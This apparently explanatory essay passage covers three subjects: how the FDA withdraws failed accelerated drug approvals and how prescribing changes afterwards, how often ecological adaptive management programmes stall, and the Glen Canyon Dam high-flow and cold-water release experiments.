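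Ocaliva took longer to withdraw. In 2021 the FDA restricted its use after finding 25 cases of serious liver injury, according to epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025). In 2024 the confirmatory evidence was insufficient, an advisory committee voted against full approval, and the FDA refused it. But the agency let the drug stay on sale under its accelerated approval while it considered more data, including a comparison with untreated patients that favoured the drug. It asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva only in 2025, after finding further safety problems. The European Commission had already revoked the drug's conditional authorisation, as MedCity News reported. By then American patients had alternatives, because the FDA had approved two new drugs for the disease in 2024.

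Without first proposing a withdrawal, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping its gene therapy Elevidys after several patients died of liver failure. Parents of boys with the disease it treats protested, and the agency reversed its decision for patients who can still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues argue that the slower procedure at least lets patients comment and prepare. This is a fair argument for notice periods, but it is weaker when a treatment may be killing people.

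Accelerated approvals can also stay in place after a trial fails, as with two other Duchenne drugs made by Sarepta. In November 2025, the company published results showing that after 96 weeks, patients taking the drugs had no statistically significant advantage in climbing stairs over those on placebo. Sarepta said it would still seek full approval.

### How prescribing changes

Two studies in *JAMA Oncology* measured what doctors did when trials failed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the first in *Study*. In it, Ravi Parikh and colleagues used the health records of 4,342 patients treated between May 2016 and March 2022. They tracked the use of three immunotherapy drugs (Tecentriq, Keytruda and Opdivo) in five cancers for which the drugs later lost their approval. The table shows the share of new treatments that used one of these drugs.

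| Cancer | Before publication of the failed trial | Between publication and withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triple-negative breast | 24.1% | 8.6% |
| Bladder | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Liver | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Stomach | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| Small-cell lung | 21.0% | 2.5% |
| All five | 35.5% | 15.7% |

Many doctors evidently responded to the trial results, because use of the drugs fell by more than half before the indications formally ended. Newer treatments may explain some of the fall. Doctors still chose a drug that had failed its trial for about one in six new treatments, and for more than one in three new treatments for stomach cancer.

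The second study, by Catherine Hwang and colleagues, covers the period after withdrawal, using insurance data on 762,752 patients and four indications of drugs that stayed on sale for other uses. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that monthly use of idelalisib (Zydelig) fell by 63 per million patients after withdrawal. Use of Tecentriq for breast cancer fell by 28 per million and use of romidepsin (Istodax) by 344, though the romidepsin estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 77 to 611).

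Use did not always fall to zero. There was a medical reason to keep using romidepsin, because the trial had shown a possible benefit in some subtypes of lymphoma. Hwang's team could not separate the effect of the FDA's decision from that of the trial results or of insurers refusing to pay. All the patients had commercial insurance, so the study provides little evidence about older people on Medicare. Together, the two studies suggest that removing an indication mostly completes a decline in use that the trial results started.

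### Which step fails most often

The table below shows how long the evidence took to arrive for seven failed approvals, and how long removal took after that. For the three contested drugs, the second period starts when the results were published or reached the FDA. The result for Trodelvy, which is still approved for breast cancer, comes from Fierce Pharma's *Gilead pulls Trodelvy's approval in bladder cancer after trial flop, FDA discussions*.

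| Drug and use | Approval to failed trial | Failed trial to removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avastin, breast cancer | 21 months | 24 months |
| Makena, preterm birth | 97 months | 49 months |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | 2 months | 33 months |
| Opdivo, small-cell lung cancer | Under 5 months | At least 24 months |
| Tecentriq, previously treated bladder cancer | About 1 year | About 4 years |
| Trodelvy, bladder cancer | 37 months | 6 months |
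| Zepzelca, small-cell lung cancer | 72 months | Under 4 months |

The decision took at least two years after the evidence arrived in the first five cases, and six months or less in the two most recent. These cases are prominent, several of them because the decision was slow, so they probably exaggerate how often slow decisions delay withdrawal. In Hwang's four cases, the wait for the trial results ranged from 12 to 113 months, and the wait for withdrawal from 1 to 47 months.

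Today the step that fails most often is probably finding out that a drug doesn't work, because confirmatory trials often run late and leave the FDA with no result to act on. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 federal count of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, the trials had missed their original completion dates. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, September 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA requires after approval, for devices as well as drugs, were still behind schedule or overdue.

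Failures to decide are rarer but harder to excuse, because the FDA already has the evidence. They are also easier to fix, as the 2021 review showed. Once the FDA decides to withdraw an approval, the withdrawal seldom fails, although some off-label use continues. In the formula *q* = *d* × *a* × *f*, medicines have a much higher *f* than buried waste, and *d* is usually the weakest factor.

The average time from approval to withdrawal of a cancer indication fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. If those periods refer to the year of approval, the drop is probably exaggerated, for the same reason as the recent gain in conversion times.

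### What withdrawal cannot restore

Tazverik came off the market faster than any drug in the last table, but patients had already suffered lasting harm. In a lymphoma trial, 18 of the 318 patients who took it (5.7%) had developed new blood cancers by 6 March 2026, while nobody in the comparison group had. Its maker, Ipsen, announced a worldwide withdrawal three days later, according to CURE (2026). The FDA reported that three of the 18 died and 14 had not recovered. Some of the cancers appeared after patients had stopped treatment, so stopping the drug did not eliminate the risk. Elevidys, a gene therapy, has a similar problem because patients receive it once and cannot discontinue it.

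Other patients lose time they may not have. Someone with previously treated small-cell lung cancer may have less than a year to live, so a few months on the wrong drug can be most of the time left. However, Zepzelca caused fewer severe side effects than chemotherapy (35% of patients versus 64%), so those months may have been easier for some patients.

A withdrawal can also end the effort to find out whether a drug works. Karyopharm, the maker of Xpovio, never completed the phase 3 trial it was required to run for lymphoma, according to HealthTree's *FDA Withdraws Selinexor (Xpovio) Approval for People with DLBCL*. When the company gave up the lymphoma approval in April 2026, the FDA released it from that trial and a second one on dosing because they were "no longer needed". Doctors had been able to prescribe Xpovio for this lymphoma for almost six years, and they may never find out whether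 it helped.

Withdrawing a drug can be a mistake, and the FDA can correct it for later patients. The leukaemia drug Mylotarg lost its approval in 2011 and returned in 2017 at a lower dose. Iressa, a lung cancer drug, lost its approval in 2012 and returned in 2015 for patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation. In both cases researchers had found an effective way to use the drug, but in the meantime most American patients who might have benefited could not get it.

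## Adaptive management and why programmes often stop adapting

Adaptive management is a way of learning about a natural system by acting on it, monitoring the result and revising the action, following a plan made beforehand. The manager of a dammed river, for example, has only one river to learn from, and its fish and sandbars respond to the weather as well as to the dam. This makes learning harder than in a drug trial, where a company can compare hundreds of patients who take its drug with hundreds who do not. But the manager can go on adjusting the flow for as long as the dam stands, while the FDA eventually has to confirm a drug or withdraw it.

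### Origins and the basic cycle

The ecologists C.S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the mid-1970s. Rist's *Adaptive management* describes it as a response to the scale of the uncertainty in managing natural resources and to disappointing attempts to predict outcomes with models. Holling and colleagues set out the method in a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), by the legal scholars Ruhl and Fischman, explains that Holling's group was criticising environmental impact assessment, in which an agency predicts a project's effects, makes its decision and need not check the prediction afterwards. Walters's *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986) went further and concluded that "deliberately experimental policies" should be a basic part of resource management.

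Lists of the steps vary, but a full cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Managers agree on a goal and state at least two rival models of how the system works.
2. They choose an action, which can be to do nothing.
3. They write down what each model predicts will happen.
4. They carry out the action and monitor the system.
5. They compare the result with the predictions and put more trust in the model that did better.
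6. They revise the action and begin again.

Lee (1999) distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error, which aims only to solve the problem at hand (*Appraising Adaptive Management*). Someone who tries one flow, dislikes the result and tries another may find a flow that works without learning why, and so have little basis for choosing a new one when conditions change.

### Updating between two models

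An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Managers want to know whether releasing a flood from a dam will rebuild the sandbars downstream. In the first model, the riverbed still holds plenty of sand, and the sandbars have an 80% chance of growing after a flood. In the second, the dam has trapped most of the sand, and the chance is 30%. The managers start by giving each model a 50% chance of being right.

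They release a flood and the sandbars grow. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the first model's chance of being right is now

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

If the sandbars also grow after a second flood, the figure rises to about 88%. A third flood with no growth would lower it to 67%. The calculation assumes that one of the two models is correct. If the sandbars depend on something neither model includes, such as the season, the managers could become confident in a wrong model.

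### Passive and active forms

Managers often have to choose between the action that looks best now and the one that would teach them most. In passive adaptive management, they take the action that looks best and learn from whatever happens. In active adaptive management, they choose actions partly for what they will teach. (Some researchers draw the line differently and call the method passive if it refines a single model and active if it tests several.)

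Suppose that sandbar growth is worth 10 and that each flood costs 6 in lost electricity. Managers start by giving each of the two models a 50% chance of being right, so they put the chance of growth at 55%, halfway between the models' predictions. A flood is then worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, and passive managers would not release one. With no floods to observe, they would still give each model a 50% chance ten years later.

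Active managers might release one flood as a test. If the sandbars grow, the chance of growth next time rises to 66%, and each later flood is worth about +0.64. If they do not grow, the probability that the first model is right falls to 22%, and the managers stop. With ten more floods available, the test is worth 0.55 × 10 × 0.64 − 0.5, or about +3.0, even if the managers learn nothing from the later floods.

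This gain comes from the same source as the quasi-option value of an uncut forest, and it depends on managers changing course when the evidence warrants it. If they would release all eleven floods whatever the first one showed, the series would be worth −5.5, and monitoring would only add to the cost. A shift in probability from 50% to 73% or 88% does not affect the river by itself. Someone has to agree in advance how to respond, for example by continuing the floods while the first model's probability is above 60%, the break-even point with these numbers, and stopping if it falls below.

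Agreeing on a rule after seeing the result would be harder, because the electricity company and the river guides would by then know which rule suited them. Whoever stood to lose could dispute the models or ask for another test, much as Covis did when it argued that the Makena trial had studied the wrong women.

*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) notes that passive management makes sense when further information would hardly improve the results, and that it can be cheaper and easier to carry out than active management. Active experiments can also be wasteful if they are too small to show which model is right. If a small flood had a 50% chance of growing the sandbars under the first model and a 45% chance under the second, one success would raise the first model's probability only from 50% to 53%.

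### How often anyone completes the cycle

*Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) reviews more than 100 attempts to apply the method, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Most failed, in that nobody ran the planned experiment, and the few experiments that were run had serious monitoring problems. Walters was one of the method's two founders, so he had good reason to want it to succeed.

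Westgate and colleagues systematically searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 relevant articles that mentioned adaptive management. Only 61 of these claimed to have carried it out, and they described 54 separate projects. Only 27 of the projects came with quantitative results, and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less.

The often-quoted figure of under 5% (61 out of 1,336) is not a success rate, because many of the articles were never meant to report a project. Thirteen out of 54 is a fairer measure, though it may also be too low. Some good projects probably appear only in government reports, which the search did not cover. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up, and some of these may have gone on to finish. The figure could also be too high, because researchers rarely publish accounts of projects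 that collapsed.

A newer review, *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), covers 65 papers on wildlife. It counts obstacles and does not give a new failure rate, but Månsson and colleagues thought that only a few projects had used the method to improve results.

### Why programmes stall

Walters blamed three institutional problems: too little money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a complicated programme. Månsson and colleagues' count broadly supports this. Of the obstacles for which the papers offered evidence, 73% lay in the management process itself, including vague goals, short budgets, staff turnover and poor leadership. Another 14% came from laws and institutions and 13% from the ecosystem. These percentages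 count how often papers mention a problem, so they don't show which problem stops the most programmes.

Monitoring is easy to cut because the river or forest looks the same the next day. It can also be expensive. Monitoring for the Northwest Forest Plan, which has governed logging on 24.4 million acres of Washington and Oregon since 1994, had a reported cost of $50 million. Ruhl and Fischman point out that Congress mostly pays for the first round of planning and not for the later rounds, in which managers would use what they had learned. They suggest that Congress buy annuities for these programmes so that funding continues after attention moves elsewhere.

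A legal duty to adapt doesn't guarantee monitoring. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to marine reserves, and many local people helped choose the sites. But in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters complains of little commitment to monitoring whether any of the reserves was doing good.

Experiments face other obstacles too. A good experiment compares strongly different treatments, which may mean logging more heavily or burning more often than the rules normally allow. If a rare animal has only a few populations left, there may be too few to set any aside as a comparison group. Westgate and colleagues add that running an experiment means admitting to not knowing the answer, which senior officials and politicians may find threatening. Researchers also have little incentive to persist, since articles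 on adaptive management projects attracted no more citations than other articles in the same journals.

Programmes also depend heavily on particular people. When a project's champion leaves, the partnerships between scientists and managers that kept it going can fall apart. Westgate and colleagues found no published case in which the demands of monitoring had ended a project. They suspected this was because people seldom write up such endings, but many programmes may also have no clear end. An agency stops collecting data one year and carries on with the last flow or logging rule it chose, so the option to undo that rule lapses.

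### Adaptive management as a way of postponing decisions

Ruhl and Fischman make the more serious charge that agencies use the term "adaptive management" for something else, which they call "a/m-lite". This stripped-down version almost always lacks testable hypotheses and often has no procedure for learning. At its worst, it is a pretext for putting off a difficult decision. US rules on replacing destroyed wetlands, for example, require developers to write an adaptive management plan but leave the local engineer to work out the measures when something goes wrong. Ruhl (2011) remarks that federal rules are full of praise for "learning while doing" but leave out the experiments.

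Managers of the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming wanted to phase out winter feeding and reduce the herd from about 13,000 to 11,000, against strong local opposition. They chose an option labelled "adaptive management" and promised a structured framework of criteria for ending the feeding, but did not specify the criteria in the plan. A federal court nevertheless upheld the plan in 2010.

Other agencies have been less successful in court. By May 2010, federal courts had ruled on the legality of adaptive management in 31 decisions, and the government had lost more than half. The judges' reasons are more informative than this record, because some of the losses had nothing to do with the adaptive part of the plan and agencies lose many such cases anyway. The Forest Service, for example, won only 58% of 729 challenges to its decisions between 1989 and 2002.

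Judge Oliver Wanger of California reached different conclusions about two adaptive plans for the dams and pumps that move water through the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise protected fish. For the delta smelt, the agencies had drawn up an elaborate table of risk criteria, and if the criteria were met, a working group had to convene and consider changes. Wanger rejected this plan in 2007 because the group could meet, consider changes and do nothing. In 2008 he accepted the adaptive part of the salmon plan because it imposed definite requirements on the operators and obliged the agencies to reopen their formal review of how the dams and pumps affected the fish if the water reached 56°F.

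The trigger in the smelt plan led only to a meeting. It raised the chance of noticing a fault (*d*) but did little to raise the chance that someone would act (*a*). The salmon trigger also began with a review, but operators had to meet binding limits in the meantime.

Courts have also asked whether the promised remedy would work. When a mining company wanted to expand a gold mine in Nevada, the impact statement said that if monitoring showed damage to streams and springs, the company would prepare a detailed plan to restore them. An appeal court found this inadequate because nobody had assessed whether such measures would work.

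Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, repeated the exercise with all federal opinions published up to the start of 2015. The most common failings were unclear objectives and processes, no monitoring thresholds, and no defined action once a threshold was crossed. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an American campaign group, likewise found in a memo that courts tend to uphold plans with specific monitoring and thresholds for action. Courts generally do not require an agency to run experiments or test hypotheses, so a plan can survive a legal challenge even if its managers learn very little from it.

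Courts can also stop an agency from quietly dropping its monitoring. The Northwest Forest Plan required surveys for many rare species, and some of these surveys had to be done before any logging. In 2004 the Bush administration removed the requirement, but a district court overturned the change. The court held that the government could change its policy, but first had to analyse and disclose the consequences of ending the surveys. People living near Stocamine had no such protection when the French parliament rewrote the rules on permanent storage.

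### When fixed commitments block learning

Ruhl has argued that the law is part of the problem. Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, introduces a debate in which Ruhl treats existing legal requirements as a handicap to managers who need to adjust as they learn, while Bruce Pardy, another legal scholar, fears that adaptive management without legal constraints can become anything an agency wants. Under US administrative law, an agency is expected to hear objections, make one final decision and defend it. An agency that revises its plan every year may have to repeat some of that procedure each time, which gives it a reason to stop revising or to write a plan so vague that it never needs revision. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, conclude that administrative law needs to change.

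The barnacle goose's legal protection has outlived its purpose. European countries protected the species when it was rare, and within three or four decades it had become the continent's most abundant goose. Månsson and colleagues report that this protection now rules out a goal of reducing the population, even though the geese damage crops and hunters can still shoot much less common species. For the pink-footed goose, by contrast, countries agreed on a target population and hunting quotas, and numbers have been approaching the target.

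Fixed triggers can go wrong in a similar way. If the managers in the sandbar example had bound themselves to stop the floods after two failures, and then found that both floods had come in the wrong season, the rule would have ended the programme just as they had learned something useful.

This is a good argument against making triggers permanent, but not against having them. A conservation plan for the Natomas Basin, near Sacramento, had quantified objectives and compulsory measures such as buying land for wildlife, and allowed managers to adjust both. Wanger compared it favourably with the smelt plan, although the Natomas plan was less detailed. An agency can likewise commit itself to a particular response unless it publishes its reasons for changing the trigger. That leaves room to learn, while making it harder to ignore an unwelcome result. Some conflict remains, because developers want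 their obligations to be final and environmental groups want promises that nobody can later weaken.

### Which actions suit the method

A 2007 order from the US Interior Department lists conditions for using adaptive management. The decision must matter, the objectives must be clear, and managers must have a later chance to apply what they learn. They must also be able to express their uncertainty as competing models and set up monitoring that can distinguish between them. In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai found that many supposed examples lacked essential features of the method, and they proposed their own criteria for when to use it.

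Adaptive management is best suited to actions whose effects show quickly and which managers can easily change. One of the strongest cases is the management of American waterfowl, which had run for 25 years when Westgate and colleagues reviewed it. Researchers count the birds every year and compare the numbers with the predictions of several models, so managers can correct a mistake within a few seasons. Studies of how fire affects a landscape, by contrast, can take decades. If each result took ten years, gathering the same evidence as the two floods in the sandbar example would take 20, and by then the climate and the managers may both have changed.

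Adaptive management may still suit an irreversible action if managers can take it in small steps. Foresters cannot put back an old forest, but they can log a few plots in different ways and use the results to decide about the rest. New Zealand conservationists learned something useful from reintroducing the hihi, a rare bird, to Mokoia Island, even though the reintroduction failed. Dam operators cannot experiment on separate plots, because every release affects the whole river downstream. They can change the next release, so researchers at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona have tested rival models against the river's response to each flood.

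## The Glen Canyon Dam programme and its high-flow experiments

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, about 15 miles upstream of the Grand Canyon. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs it, completed it in 1963. Since 1997 the US Interior Department has run an adaptive management programme to limit the damage downstream. The programme can change how much water leaves the dam, when, and from what depth. Because it cannot remove the dam, it can restore an earlier pattern of releases but not the river as it was before 1963.

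### What the dam did to the river

Before the dam, spring floods carried sand through the canyon and dropped some of it in eddies along the banks. The resulting sandbars served as beaches and campsites and sheltered young fish in the slack water behind them. Wind blew sand from the bars over archaeological sites, which helped protect the sites.

Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, traps nearly all the sand from upstream. The river below the dam gets less than 5% of its former sand supply, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026), and most of what reaches the upper canyon comes from one tributary, the Paria River. The dam also ended the annual floods and made the river rise and fall with the demand for electricity. In a presentation, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) says these changes in flow and sand supply have shrunk sandbars and campsites.

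For decades the lake was so deep that the turbines drew cold water from far below the surface. The cold made breeding difficult for the humpback chub, a native fish that the government lists as threatened. But it suited rainbow trout, which anglers prize, and it kept out predators that need warm water. As the lake has fallen, its warm surface layer, where smallmouth bass live, has come closer to the turbine intakes.

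### Who decides

The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Interior Secretary to operate the dam so as to protect and improve the canyon's natural and cultural resources and its value to visitors. This duty is subject to the treaties, compacts and laws that divide up the river's water. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program*, a 1995 environmental impact statement found many uncertainties about how releases affected the river and proposed adaptive management. The Secretary signed the decision in October 1996.

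The Adaptive Management Work Group, a stakeholder group, has 25 seats besides the chair, divided among six tribal bodies, the seven states that share the river, federal and state agencies, environmental and recreation groups, and buyers of the dam's electricity. Its charter, in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), gives it only an advisory role. The Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, part of the U.S. Geological Survey, does most of the science. For each experiment, a separate planning team, mainly from federal agencies and the seven states, makes a recommendation, and the Interior Department decides.

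Such a broad group lets most of the affected parties be heard, but it can be slow. In early 2018 the programme committed to developing agreed measures of whether the river was improving. The research centre had completed them by August 2025, but they still had to go through review.

### How a high-flow experiment works

A high-flow experiment is a planned release of a large volume of water to rebuild the sandbars. It goes through six steps:

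1. Researchers measure how much sand storms have washed into the Colorado from the Paria.
2. Modellers calculate how large a flood this sand can support without leaving Marble Canyon, the upper part of the Grand Canyon, with less sand than it had at the start of the accounting period.
3. The planning team considers the likely effects on fish, archaeological sites, electricity and the lake. The bureau notifies the tribes and invites them to consult.
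4. The Interior Department approves or rejects the flood.
5. Operators run the available turbines hard and open the outlet pipes, which bypass them. The flood stirs up sand from the riverbed and drops it in the eddies.
6. Researchers survey the sandbars and return later to see how much of the new sand remains.

A high-flow experiment does not change the total amount of water the dam releases in a year, because operators release less at other times. It does reduce electricity generation, because water sent through the outlet pipes bypasses the turbines.

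The first experiment, in 1996, overturned an assumption behind the whole plan. Managers had thought that sand from the tributaries would build up on the riverbed over several years, so they didn't time the flood to follow a large delivery of sand. According to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026), there was less sand than the 1995 impact statement had assumed, and the flood scoured the lower parts of sandbars in Marble Canyon. Researchers then re-examined the older measurements and found that sand did not accumulate from year to year at moderate or high releases from the dam. The river fitted neither model in the earlier sandbar example, because it has enough sand for a useful flood soon after a storm, but most of that sand is gone if managers wait for years.

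A rule from 2002 applied this lesson by calling for a two-day flood in January if enough sand arrived the previous autumn. Large amounts of sand arrived between September and November 2004. To keep it until January, operators would have had to limit the dam's releases in December, a month of peak demand for electricity. The Interior Department approved a different plan, according to *Influence of Glen Canyon Dam Operations on Downstream Sand Resources*, and operators released the flood that November.

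In 2012 the department adopted a standing protocol, so managers no longer had to seek a separate environmental approval for each flood. Each year they compared the amount of sand in the river with a threshold, and if there was enough they could propose a release. Six floods have taken place under this protocol, after three earlier ones. The sizes below are approximate peak flows in cubic feet per second (cfs).

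| Date | Peak flow | Time at or near the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March–April 1996 | 45,000 cfs | 7 days |
| November 2004 | 41,000 cfs | 60 hours |
| March 2008 | 42,000 cfs | 60 hours |
| November 2012 | 42,000 cfs | 24 hours |
| November 2013 | 35,000 cfs | 96 hours |
| November 2014 | 37,500 cfs | 96 hours |
| November 2016 | 36,000 cfs | 96 hours |
| November 2018 | 38,000 cfs | 60 hours |
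| April 2023 | 39,500 cfs | 72 hours |

Even the largest was only about half the size of a typical spring flood before the dam.

### How long the sand lasts

The floods build sandbars. After each of the three floods from 2012 to 2014, more than half of the monitored sandbars had grown. The Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, wrote that river runners had their best camping beaches in years after the 2023 flood. That is only an impression from people who wanted the flood, but it agrees with the surveys of earlier floods.

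Ordinary dam releases start to erode the new sand as soon as a flood ends, and much of the sand from the 2008 flood was gone within about six months. AZCentral's *The sand is there but low water levels halt a controlled flood* (2021) describes the floods as a temporary repair. Sustained high releases erode the sandbars fastest, so a wet year that fills the lake can damage the beaches.

A single flood is therefore of limited use, and the sandbars depend on how often floods occur. There were five floods from 2012 to 2018, but only one from 2019 to the summer of 2026.

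The programme has also learned from gentler experiments. Many aquatic insects lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the river drops. To protect them, operators kept the flow steady at weekends in the summers of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Researchers had predicted more midges, an important food for fish, but in the first three years they found more caddisflies and no increase in midges, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*. The experiment shows how adaptive management should work, because it tested a prediction that could fail and operators could reverse the change within days.

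### Floods that did not happen

Managers are not obliged to release a flood when the river has enough sand. The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) lists three floods since 2016, and four years (2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025) in which there was enough sand but no flood. Counting all four years slightly overstates the missed chances, because some of the sand from 2022 was probably still there for the flood of April 2023.

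In 2021 the main obstacle to a flood was the lake's low level. There was enough sand for a flood of 192 hours, twice as long as any since the first one in 1996. It would have cost $3.7 million in lost electricity and lowered the lake by 5 feet, to within about 10 feet of the buffer that protects the turbines. A 60-hour flood would have cost $1.3 million and lowered the lake by about 2 feet. A bureau official told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the agency had expected unacceptable effects.

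Loomis (2025), in *Feds won't flood the #GrandCanyon this spring*, reports that officials decided against a high-flow experiment in spring 2025, citing continuing repair work on the dam and in the river below it.

By that autumn there was again enough sand for a flood. The bureau publicly attributed the decision against one largely to the federal government shutdown, which kept staff away and limited their ability to monitor the results. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program Technical Work Group (TWG) Meeting Summary* (2025) also mentions operational constraints. The shutdown lasted 43 days and also delayed several monitoring trips.

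Lack of monitoring is a good reason to postpone a flood run as an experiment, but a weaker reason to postpone one run to maintain beaches. An unmonitored flood would have taught researchers little, but it would still have rebuilt some beaches. After nine floods, managers know fairly well that a flood on fresh sand enlarges the sandbars. But as long as they treat each flood as an experiment, a gap in the science budget can stop it.

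Sand that arrived in summer 2025 could still count towards a flood the next spring, because a 2024 rule change had introduced a year-long accounting period starting on 1 July. In February 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation reported that the river had met the spring trigger. In April the river had enough sand for a 27-hour flood at 32,400 cfs, according to the bureau's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program Technical Work Group (TWG) Meeting Summary* (2026). By May the planning team was considering a flood of only 12 hours, on 23 June.

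Support for this small flood was mixed. Some members of the team worried about forecasts of low flows and about running two experiments at once. They also thought it would be hard to convince the public that a flood does not use extra water. Others pointed out that even a short, small flood could teach them something about beaches and archaeological sites. Walton (2026) reports in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration decided against it.

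Like the trigger in the delta smelt plan, the sand trigger leads only to a discussion. An automatic flood would be risky when the lake's surface is close to the level of the turbine intakes. But the department could commit to releasing a flood whenever the river has enough sand and the lake is above a stated level, unless it publishes its reasons for refusing.

Monitoring is becoming harder too. The programme's budget fell by about 15% in the 2026 financial year, to roughly $10.6 million, and the president's budget for 2027 would cut it to about $10.2 million. The work plan for 2025–2027 includes no funding for models of how sandbars respond to floods.

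### Cold water against smallmouth bass

Researchers first found smallmouth bass just below the dam in 2022. Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *The river that supplies 40 million Americans is down to 23%* that roughly half of the bass that pass through the turbines survive. The survivors can breed if the river is warm enough. Smallmouth bass already eat humpback chub in the upper part of the river system, where agencies spend millions of dollars a year to control the bass. If the bass became established below the dam, the bureau expects controlling them to be difficult, expensive and probably unsuccessful.

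To prevent this, operators can open the outlet pipes, which lie about 100 feet below the turbine intakes, and mix cold water into the release. The bureau calls this a "cool mix" flow. It considers one when the river averages more than 15.5°C (60°F) for three days in a row at a chosen point downstream. River miles are measured from Lees Ferry, about 15 miles below the dam.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 proposal |
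| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target point | Mile 61 | Mile 30 | Mile 15 |
| Period | 9 July to 18 November | August to 20 October | June to 20 October |
| Cost of replacement power | $19 million | $6.5 million | $24–25 million |
| Smallmouth bass caught that year | 254 | 38 | – |
| Result | No sign of successful breeding | No sign of successful breeding | Not approved |

The results from 2024 and 2025 are encouraging, and most of the managers and scientists involved regard cold water as their best current tool. But it probably does not fully explain the results. In June 2025 the agencies also finished reshaping a slough, a warm backwater where bass could breed, and the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) reported that this had already lowered the water temperature there. The shutdown then cut monitoring short, which may have reduced the 2025 catch. But surveys in spring 2026 supported the main finding.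 In more than 20 days of sampling, crews caught only five smallmouth bass and found no sign of young from the previous two years.

The target point moved closer to the dam each year. In 2024 the bureau tried to cool the river as far as the mouth of the Little Colorado, the area where most of the canyon's chub live. In 2025 it chose mile 30 to lose less electricity, and used less than a quarter as much bypass water as the year before. The river was harder to keep at the target temperature that year. The 2026 proposal covered only the first 15 miles below Lees Ferry, but it was the most expensive because the bureau expected much warmer water and a longer season.

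Most of the planning team supported the 2026 release. The bureau expected the river to reach the trigger temperature in the first half of June. In mid-July, KJZZ (2026) reported that the water was warm enough but that the bureau had announced nothing. Later that summer, the bureau told interested groups that there would be no release, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The river below the dam was then about 20.5°C and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month, during which the delay had the same effect as a refusal.

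The bureau plans to rely on catching bass, altering more backwaters and looking for a permanent structural solution. Crews can remove the adult bass they find, but this does not stop bass from breeding while the river is warm.

### Who pays for the cold water

Utilities that buy the dam's electricity opposed the 2026 release. According to the Utah utility Heber Light & Power, the release could have bypassed about half of the dam's generation, which the utilities would have had to replace with more expensive power. The Colorado River Energy Distributors Association, which represents about 155 customers, questioned whether any remedy for a bass invasion would consistently cost more than $20–30 million a year. It also feared for the Basin Fund, the account that pays to operate the federal dams.

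This group of dams earned almost $179 million in revenue in 2025 (Thompson, 2026, *Glen Canyon Dam hydropower*). A cold-water release costing $25 million would equal about 14% of that. The Western Area Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the electricity, said in May that the Basin Fund pays for replacement power during experiments and does not recover the money from customers. Customers still face the risk that the fund will run short. The fund also pays for endangered species programmes, so a shortage could also hurt the fish.

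Some members of the public said at the May meeting that the utilities were blaming the experiments for losses that mostly came from the falling lake. Figures from Heber City partly support this. One resident's electricity bill for April rose from $86 in 2024 to $126 in 2026, but the utility had been raising its rates for five years, starting well before the first cold-water release. Even so, a utility that is already losing hydropower to drought is less able to absorb another loss.

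American Rivers, a conservation group, considers cold water the most effective defence against the bass. A field supervisor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service said that withholding it meant "giving up on the future" of the chub's recovery. Fishing guides were more immediately concerned about rainbow trout. Warm water killed nearly half of the trout below the dam in 2022, and one guide expected another hot summer to destroy the fishery.

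Tribal representatives asked managers to respect their peoples' cultural ties to the river and its native fish. Tribes also supported the sand-building floods, which help preserve ancestral sites, and some were concerned about the effects of visitors. But several tribal nations also buy federal hydropower, so their interests are mixed. Participants in the April meeting wanted tribes and other stakeholders to have a larger role in planning experiments, since most of the detailed work happens before the advisory group meets.

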